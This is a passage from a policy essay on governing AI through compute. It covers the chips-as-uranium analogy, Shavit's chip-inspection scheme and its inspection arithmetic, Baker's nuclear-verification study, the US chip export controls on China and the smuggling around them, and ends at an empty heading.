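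The comparison with uranium is older than the term "compute governance". In 2018 the report on malicious uses of AI suggested, though only in an appendix, monitoring computing hardware as inspectors monitor fissile material. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons about powerful technologies in the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Baker made the parallel explicit in 2023 by comparing verified accounts of uranium with verified accounts of advanced AI chips. Others may well have made the comparison earlier in talks or unpublished notes, so it is not possible to say who made it first.

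### Compute as a market

In August 2022, Belfield, who had written about activism among AI researchers, published "Compute and Antitrust" with Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer. The paper argued that competition authorities should pay attention to the AI hardware supply chain, from chip design to cloud services. These authorities had the advantage of already existing, unlike the bodies that other writers were imagining. They could demand documents from companies, investigate a dominant firm and challenge a merger.

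Regulators had recently used these powers against a chip deal. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in most of the world's phones, for $40 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase in December 2021, and British and European authorities also investigated it. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

But competition law conflicts with the search for a chokepoint. Tracking every AI chip is easier with fewer suppliers, while competition authorities usually want more. If antitrust cases created five rivals to Nvidia, customers would probably pay less, but a government would have more companies to watch. The two aims are easier to combine in cloud computing, where a regulator could require competing companies to follow the same reporting rules.

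### The narrow openings for arms control

Other writers on the subject studied arms control. One of them, the computer scientist Thomas Reinhold, wrote "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence," a chapter in a 2022 book he edited with Niklas Schörnig. Because software is so easy to copy and change, anyone who wants to apply the usual tools of arms control to AI has to find something other than the program to inspect.

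In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (October 2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security considered where AI might have a counterpart to fissile material. They thought a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, and compared it to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without any industrial technology. No government would have agreed to that promise, and nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops broke it.

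Yet governments did restrict some specific industrial products, such as exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth concluded from many historical cases that a limit works best when governments do not value the weapon too highly, the rule is simple, only a few countries need to agree, and each can see whether the others comply. Specific uses of AI might meet these conditions. They mentioned nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity as areas researchers were already studying.

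Early proposals described four ways to check compliance. Inspectors could examine the software, but a country could update it as soon as they left. Governments could restrict physical features, for example by banning all small armed drones, whether or not they were autonomous. They could also set rules for behavior that outsiders can observe, such as how an autonomous ship acts near other ships. Or they could restrict computing hardware.

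Scharre and Lamberth gave hardware only a few paragraphs and qualified nearly everything they said about it. Governments could restrict specialized AI chips if they could control who got them and if the forbidden military capability needed such chips, and could restrict large-scale computing if they could observe or track it. The concentrated supply chain made this more plausible. In 2020 the United States had cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan, because the factory used American equipment. But China and the United States were both building more factories, and better algorithms were reducing the computation a given task required.

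The condition about military need is a serious limitation. A small drone that recognizes and attacks people can run a modest model on a cheap chip, so a limit on large training runs would not restrict it. Hardware controls suit the most capable general models, which were not the main concern of most people working on military AI in 2022.

Scharre and Lamberth also thought that rules for new technologies should focus on a weapon's purpose, because technical details change. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not canisters, and Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. A limit in FLOP is also a technical detail. It would be clear and measurable, but developers could look for ways to get a dangerous model with less computation.

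### Shavit's design for inspecting chips

Under earlier proposals, an authority could at best have learned that somebody was doing a lot of computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, tried to work out how an inspector could learn what the computing was for. The title refers to DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Shavit compared AI chips with dual-use centrifuges. Training a useful model and training a criminal one require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. A government that could not tell them apart might end up restricting both.

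Shavit's design has two parties, a developer and a verifier. The verifier could be a national regulator or an international body, and the developer could be a company or another government. He assumed the developer would break the rules if it expected to get away with it, and would be willing to attack the monitoring system.

First, the chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, would pause at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would record a hash of it, a short code computed from the whole copy. Any change to the copy would almost certainly change the code, so the developer could not later hand over different weights. Inspectors could record the code without seeing the weights.

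The verifier could learn little from a fragment of a model alone, so the developer would also keep a full record of every training run: the data in order, the settings, and the weights at regular intervals. To test the record, the verifier would pick a few short stretches and repeat the training from one saved set of weights to the next. The result should closely match the saved weights, but not exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. This would take far less computation than repeating the whole run.

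Developers would not want to show inspectors their data or weights, so Shavit proposed running the checks on a cluster of chips that both sides trusted and that had no connection to the outside world. Programs there would test whether the training run had followed the rules, and inspectors would see only the result. Besides the amount of compute, a verifier could check whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, or whether the finished model scored above an agreed level on a test.

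None of this would help if a developer had chips that nobody knew about. Shavit proposed that an international group of governments count AI chips at the factories, track them through packaging, and record each chip's owner in a directory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nm or below. If chips went missing, whoever last held them would be responsible.

Inspectors would then choose chips from the directory at random. They would check that the developer still had each chip, read the recorded codes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that did not want inspectors in its data center could send the servers to a neutral site.

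### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors check chips at random, so they need to find only one incriminating chip from each illegal run. Suppose training is limited to about 10²⁵ FLOP and a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s. A copy of the weights from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the company could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculated the chance of catching another 10²⁵ FLOP of training beyond the limit, so the system reliably catches only runs at least twice as large as the limit.

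If the company spreads this extra computation over a year, it needs only 314 of its chips, or 0.314% of them. Shavit assumed that each chip would copy its weights about once every ten days, so a chip working on the run would have a 95% chance of having done so at least once in a month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip incriminates the company is therefore

0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.003.

The chance that *n* chips all fail to reveal the run is (1 − 0.003)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when *n* is about 770. Inspectors would have to check that many chips a year, or about 63 a month, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. The company would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors would have more months to find one.

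The number of checks falls steeply as the limit rises:

| Limit on training compute | Example of a model that size | Checks a year, owner with 100,000 H100s | Checks a year, 10 million H100s worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | GPT-3 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | PaLM | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 60 | 6,020 |

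Checking nearly a quarter of a company's chips every year to enforce a limit at the level of GPT-3 would be very disruptive, but checking 60 chips would not. The worldwide column matters because several companies could each contribute a few chips to a secret training run, especially if their government told them to. The verifier would then have to treat all the chips in the world as if they had one owner.

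Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the world would need. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would then have to make about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

By the same arithmetic, a limit at the size of Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need a fiftieth as many checks, or fewer than 5,000. But if the concern remained a fixed level of ability, the amount of checking would keep growing, because chips get faster and more numerous and better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach that level.

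### What Shavit left unsolved

The hardest open problem is forged records. A developer could train a forbidden model and then invent a harmless history that ends with the same weights. Researchers had already worked on the related problem of how someone can prove they trained a model, and others had found ways to fool the first methods. Shavit's verifier faces a stronger opponent, who knows the true history and may be willing to spend as much on the forgery as on the training. Shavit suggested requiring developers to register a hash of their data and settings before training, when they could not yet know the final weights. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

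A more basic gap is that scientists also use AI chips for other work, such as climate models, and the firmware cannot easily distinguish that work from AI training. Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until it could. His system would then show only that no illegal training took place on the chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring. This could be a large loophole. If 1% of 10 million H100s were exempt and one developer gathered them, it would have 100,000 chips, which at full speed could do 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days.

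Hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in use also lacked the necessary security features, but Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips overtook them. He left out gaming cards and other consumer hardware because monitoring people's home computers would be unacceptable. The system therefore could not prevent small training runs, such as those for a drone's vision, or stop anyone from running a model they had copied.

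Detection may also come too late. The calculation above is for catching a training run within about a month after it ends, when the developer already has the weights and may have sent them elsewhere. Shavit noted that the verifier could catch the run earlier by setting its detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit, though a lower threshold means more inspections. Nuclear inspectors have a little more time in some cases, because used reactor fuel needs further work before it can become a bomb.

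### Baker's qualified optimism

Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear verification, which he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, came out a month later. Baker asked whether governments would accept verification, whereas Shavit had asked whether the technology could work. He looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to limit their arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each of these three groups, the strongest verification system had no known major failure.

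Baker then asked whether the objections that governments had raised to nuclear inspections would be more serious for AI chips. He focused on secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers.

Chip owners would worry about spies, but governments had accepted similar risks before. Nearly all states had disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Something like Shavit's trusted cluster could similarly protect chip owners' secrets during inspections.

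Baker estimated that inspecting chips in data centers would be cheaper than nuclear safeguards or roughly as expensive, provided the rules applied only to training that used a great deal of compute. He sketched a system with several layers, in which inspectors would look for attempts to divert chips to undeclared sites, secret data centers that already had chips, and tampering with chips at known sites. This would resemble nuclear accounting more closely than Shavit's technical design does, since much of the work would be locating the chips.

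Nuclear precedents took decades to build. The first international safeguards covered only research reactors, because states would not accept more. Safeguards later covered all declared nuclear facilities, but inspectors began seriously looking for undeclared ones only after they had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. In the early years, officials would have considered a surprise inspection an intolerable breach of sovereignty. The International Atomic Energy Agency fairly quickly made the changes its existing powers allowed, but those that each state had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

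Baker drew two recommendations from this history. Researchers should develop affordable, attack-resistant ways to check AI chips without revealing secrets. Governments should set up a limited verification system early, with flexible powers, so that they could strengthen it quickly if a crisis made them willing to. He concluded that, with these preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large training runs would mostly be ones that nuclear arms control had managed. He called this "qualified optimism" and admitted that the preparations were "tall orders."

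The conclusion covers only the verification of training that needs many specialized chips, so it is narrower than a claim that chips are like uranium, and it does not show that governments would agree on a rule. Baker also thought governments would put up with less for AI than for nuclear weapons, because everyone had seen what nuclear weapons could do, while some of the dangers of AI were still speculative. He expected their willingness might grow if AI's risks became more pressing.

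His optimism also depends heavily on solving the technical problem that Shavit left open. If inspectors cannot tell a genuine training record from a forged one without seeing the developer's secrets, the nuclear precedents for protecting secrets are not much help. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop with specialists from several fields to list what researchers still had to find out before chips could reliably report how much compute a training run had used, how the chips were connected, or where they were.

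## What did the October 2022 chip export controls test?

On October 7, 2022, the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It was the first large attempt by a government to deny a rival the input that Hwang, Khan and others had singled out. The rule tested whether outsiders could keep AI chips from a large and determined country, but not whether chips would work as the basis of an agreement, because China had not agreed to any limits.

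### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send China any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training clusters need fast links because developers split a large model across many chips that constantly pass results to one another. Game consoles don't need such links, so the second limit kept them out of the rule. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion operations and 600 gigabytes a second, barely met both limits.

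The bureau said it would refuse most license applications by default, which made the license requirement close to a ban. The requirement applied to anyone operating in China, even an American company with a data center there.

The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced memory chips and processors of about 16 nm and below. Another provision covered any item subject to American export law, however ordinary, if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made such chips.

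Many of these goods never pass through the United States, so the bureau controlled them through a "foreign direct product" rule. The rule gives it authority over an item made abroad if the item was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose major equipment was made with them. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so Chinese designers could no longer have their best AI chips made at TSMC. A foreign competitor to Nvidia would face the same restriction.

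The most unusual part of the rule required Americans to get a license before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China, including by servicing foreign machines that the rest of the rule did not cover. Earlier limits of this kind generally applied only to people who knew that their work served a forbidden purpose, such as a missile program, but the new one applied even when they could not tell what the chips were for. The bureau justified this by citing "military-civil fusion," China's policy of sharing technology between its companies and its armed forces, which makes the final use of a chip hard to determine.

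This provision mattered because chip factories rely on their suppliers' engineers for advice and repairs. Within days, American equipment companies began withdrawing staff from YMTC, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips. The US government was trying to control know-how, but it only had to restrict its own citizens and companies, which is much easier than tracking experts worldwide.

### Allen's four chokeholds

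Gregory Allen, who had compared AI with nuclear weapons in his 2017 study with Chan, was by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He explained the strategy that October in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

Part of the policy had become public in September, when Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the US government had stopped them from selling their best chips to China. Critics objected that this would help Chinese chip designers by forcing Nvidia's customers in China to buy from them. Until then, Nvidia had made about 95% of AI chip sales in China, by one estimate, and its Chinese competitors had too few customers to pay for better designs.

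Allen thought the reasoning was sound but that the October rule addressed the problem. A Chinese designer with new customers would still need American design software and a factory. Foreign factories could not take its orders for advanced AI chips, Chinese factories could not buy the American machines to make them, and Chinese companies trying to build those machines could not buy American components. Flynn had made a similar argument in 2020, warning that restricting chips without restricting the equipment would help fund China's own industry. Allen described the policy as strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill."

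He also expected the government to hold the performance limits constant, whereas during the 1990s it had kept raising the speed at which a computer needed a license. With fixed limits, the chips China could legally buy would fall further behind with each new generation.

Several of the weaknesses Allen identified proved important. Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad could still buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a far harder job without much more money. Chinese factories had been stockpiling equipment because they expected restrictions. And the controls were "fundamentally unilateral," although Japan and the Netherlands made some of the machines China needed. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) describes a choice between acting immediately and taking longer to win over allies. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023,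 but Chinese factories bought machines in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled that year.

### Did the research shape the rule?

The evidence that earlier research shaped the rule is circumstantial. Officials who knew CSET's work were in a position to use it. Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, the year work on the controls began. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow there, also took White House jobs on technology and national security that year.

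However, the rule differed from what CSET's researchers had proposed. The government set the equipment threshold at about 16 nm instead of Khan and Flynn's 45 nm, acted before its allies did, and stopped sales of the best chips even to commercial buyers in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by citing military modernization, the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and surveillance. It was concerned with AI mainly as a means to these ends. In the rule's background section, it cited its earlier restrictions and the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment.

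Those earlier restrictions offer a competing explanation for the October 2022 controls. According to Allen, the 2015 ban on selling Intel processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers ended direct sales but not indirect ones, and U.S. officials eventually gave up trying to separate military buyers from commercial ones. The U.S. government had also already used its authority over foreign-made chips against Huawei. It seems likely that the research helped officials choose their targets, while the decision to act came more from the rivalry with China and the failure of narrower controls. Only internal records could show how much each contributed.

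### Denial without inspection

In mid-2023, Lennart Heim told CyberScoop that AI was "being governed right now by the U.S. government," because American officials were deciding which chips went to China. The article, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, describes the export controls as a preview of what an international system might look like.

The October 2022 controls left out most of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does. China did not declare its chips, and no inspectors counted them. No one limited how much computing power China or the United States could have, so American companies kept building larger clusters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least commits the recognized nuclear powers to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

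The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers states something in return for complying. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, a London nonprofit, told CyberScoop that most states like the International Atomic Energy Agency because it helps them with radiotherapy, power plants and the like. The chip rule gave China nothing for complying, so it most resembles the nuclear controls on suppliers, but without the inspections that accompany them.

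### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, a version of the A100 that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later modified the much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both modified chips were legal to sell in China.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnection limit. It relied instead on a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the A100 this is

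312 × 16 = 4,992.

The new rule required a license for data-center chips scoring 4,800 or more, and for some lower-scoring ones with high performance for their silicon area. The bureau also extended the requirement to sales outside China to buyers headquartered in China, which addressed the gap Allen had noticed.

Nvidia then made the H20, with a score of 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400.

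| Chip | Processing score | Interconnection (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No license | License |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | License | License |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No license | No license |

The H20 was poor for training, but it had more and faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models. This ability became more valuable as developers began building models that reason at length before answering. In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of the fast memory itself. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *U.S. Allies' Export Controls*, count four far-reaching updates to the controls in the last months of the Biden administration.

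The revisions show how hard it is to define a controlled chip. Highly enriched uranium has a physical property that an inspector can measure and a producer cannot redesign, but a chip has several properties that matter, and its designer can give up whichever one the rule specifies.

### How many chips got through

No official accounts show how many restricted chips reached China, so outsiders have to estimate. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, put the number smuggled during 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000.

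Later estimates are higher. Patel and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the production and destination of AI chips, wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Their figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million chips.

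Chinese companies also legally rented chips in other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to the bureau's 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought for use in Shanghai. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. He thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

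If that is roughly right, the controls leaked badly. But it also means China's legal imports and its own factories were not supplying enough chips.

### DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people concluded that the controls had failed. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

R1 was built on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, at a cost of $5.6 million if it had rented the chips. That price covers only the final run, not the research and failed experiments before it. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about

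6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is ten times as much computation as GPT-3 took but only slightly more than Google used for PaLM in 2022. DeepSeek made a much better model with a similar amount, as one would expect if algorithms were improving as quickly as Hernandez and Brown thought.

The H800 was legal to export to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success on those chips is better evidence that the limit was badly chosen than that China can do without good chips. The H800's slower links also hindered DeepSeek, whose engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and spent much effort keeping the others from sitting idle.

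DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. More than two years later, Jing Yang, who runs The Information's Asia bureau, said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than compute to spend it on (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*).

### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

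American policy changed direction several times after DeepSeek's release. The Biden administration had just issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and restricted exports of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April, but in July it decided to allow them again, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

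It then allowed sales of the H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory and nearly seven times the H20's processing score. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the US government began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026, charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States, and approved ten Chinese buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

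By then Beijing was restricting the imports. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be as many as 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why. AsiaOne also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import.

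Washington then tightened the rules again. Since November 19, 2026, exporters anywhere have needed a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the limit as a total processing score of 12 million at one site or a group of linked sites. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. At 35% of their top speed, that many H100s could repeat GPT-3's training run in two weeks but would need about 60 years for one the size of Grok 4's. The limit is therefore low enough to affect many companies far from the frontier.

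Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. More restrictions may follow, since the House of Representatives has passed a separate bill on remote access.

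### Failure, delay or a push?

Four years after the first rule, estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI depended heavily on how people measured the gap. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models' performance trailed by 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

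These figures can all be right. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese one scores 87. The gap is about 3%, but if an American model scored 87 eight months ago, the gap is also eight months. The percentage gap shrinks as the leading models approach the top score on a test, whether or not the follower is catching up.

People who think the controls failed point to the small gap and the smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes both points and adds that if models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most military and commercial work, states have less need for the best chips. The controls clearly fell short of the goal Allen described, which was to keep advanced AI computing out of China. Chinese companies still train models that compete with all but the best American ones.

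The case that the controls caused delay is stronger for compute. Well-funded Chinese laboratories could not get as many chips as they wanted, and had to rent compute abroad or train with less. Ahmed attributes the possible lag partly to the export controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's answers. Beijing's refusal to let in hundreds of thousands of H200s is another cause. Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the American controls. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can give a country a period of advantage and asks what that country will do with it.

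Others argue that the controls sped up the growth of China's own chip industry, much as critics had predicted in September 2022. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. In August 2026 James wrote that Chinese-made chips dominated that market.

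A large share of a restricted market can still be a small number of chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s later waiting in Hong Kong. Some of Huawei's chips also relied on foreign manufacturing. Allen reported in 2025 that, despite the controls, Huawei had obtained more than two million AI processor dies made by TSMC, enough for about a million of its newest chips. China had also been spending heavily on chip factories since 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from those factories, and Beijing's import limits have since reduced their alternatives. Neither policy has yet given China enough advanced chips for its developers to stop seeking Nvidia's.

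## Where does the comparison between chips and uranium hold, and where does it fail?

Most writers who likened AI chips to fissile material did so in a sentence or two, but Sastry and colleagues gave the comparison its own appendix in 2024. They found uranium a suggestive parallel because they considered compute easy to detect, withhold and measure, and because few companies supply it. Miners turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model whose abilities fall below or above some level. Every step is long, difficult and expensive, and an outsider could in principle monitor it.

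### Chips as centrifuges

This scheme treats chips as the counterpart of yellowcake, which is misleading because the uranium in yellowcake ends up in the bomb, while no part of a chip ends up in a model. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data center more like an enrichment plant. Data is the material these machines process, and the finished model corresponds to enriched uranium.

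Material accountancy would not work for data or models, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. That leaves only the hardware to count, so controlling chips is closer to controlling centrifuges than to safeguarding plutonium. Kemp thinks suppliers can no longer withhold centrifuge technology, but relying on old chips is a much greater handicap than relying on old centrifuges.

FLOP also has a nuclear counterpart, the separative work unit, which measures the effort of sorting isotopes. Engineers use it to measure an enrichment plant's output. Producing a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units. Dividing the work required by a plant's capacity gives the "breakout time," the shortest time in which a state could make enough material for one weapon. The same calculation works for chips. At 35% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would complete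 a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days.

### The six questions

The comparison holds well on necessity for the largest training runs. These require an enormous amount of computation, although older chips can supply it at a higher price. But the amount needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling, which is the most serious difference from uranium.

Very few companies can make AI chips, but those companies make a great many. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the AI chips covered by Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, enough to buy 2.3 million H100s at that year's price of $26,000 each.

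A large data center is much easier to detect than a few servers in an office. It draws as much power as a city and gives off heat that infrared cameras can see from a distance. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield argues for an international AI agency and a treaty on advanced chips. He includes a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data center campus beside the nuclear plant that powers it, and points out that outsiders could monitor both.

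Chips are easier to count than plutonium. They are whole objects, like intact fuel assemblies, so an inspector's count should match the register exactly. But there is no agreed significant quantity for chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium is equally significant from year to year, while the importance of a thousand chips depends on their speed and on what developers have learned to do with them.

The export controls on China are mixed evidence on whether a country can be denied chips, since many got through but Chinese laboratories still wanted more. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input that others can be kept from getting, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in few places. This overstates how scarce uranium is. Bomb material, like chips, is scarce mainly because processing the raw material is difficult.

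Chips differ most from uranium on separability, or how easily peaceful use can be told apart from military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a firm line between the two, while an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how firm the nuclear line is, since France reprocesses used fuel for civilian reactors, and reprocessing separates plutonium that could also be used in weapons. However, inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level, whereas no measurement of a chip reveals whether its owner is training a medical model or a model that designs weapons.

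Uranium is also easier to regulate because its main peaceful use is to generate electricity, and nobody needs to watch the people who use the electricity. With chips, the customers who might do harm use the controlled item themselves, so effective monitoring comes much closer to surveillance. The usual reply is to monitor only above a high limit. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and all chips not meant for AI, which would spare most users from monitoring but would also miss anyone who can do harm with a small model.

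### Chips give off no radiation

Radiation detectors at a port can pick up plutonium in a shipping container, and inspectors can identify the exact material from its radiation, but a crate of AI chips looks like any other crate of electronics.

A working chip can, however, exchange messages with a distant computer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this could show roughly where the chip is. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

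Because a smuggler could disconnect a chip, *The Closing Window* proposes that new chips should stop working unless they keep proving their location. That would give the system's operator more power than the International Atomic Energy Agency has ever had, since the agency cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Countries that import their chips would have good reason to refuse, especially if the United States controlled the system.

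### Copied weights

Sastry and colleagues found no nuclear parallel to releasing a model's weights. A bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, whereas the weights are the finished product.

*The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest public models come to about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run, so even an honest developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all.

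Chip controls therefore have to work before a dangerous model exists. Safety features offer little protection after a model's release because, as Klyman and Piliero note, users can remove them cheaply with a little further training.

Defenders reply that companies can guard weights, and that chips still limit how much anyone can do with a stolen model. A thief with two servers, for example, can run only a few copies at once. That limit would constrain a state that wants millions of automated researchers or hackers, but it would do little to stop one person who needs one set of instructions.

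### Small models taught by large ones

Distillation lets a developer get much of a large model's ability without repeating its training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. A company could use distillation to avoid a legal limit on training compute by secretly training a large model, never releasing it, and selling a smaller model whose own training fell below the limit.

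A small model distilled from a large one still depends on it. If inspectors can catch the large model's training run, the company has nothing to distill, and a rule could also count that run's computation toward the small model's total. Distillation weakens chip limits more once somebody has legally trained and released the large model. Other developers can then train their own models on its answers, so a limit on their chips delays them less than it would if they had to train from scratch.

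### Training in many places

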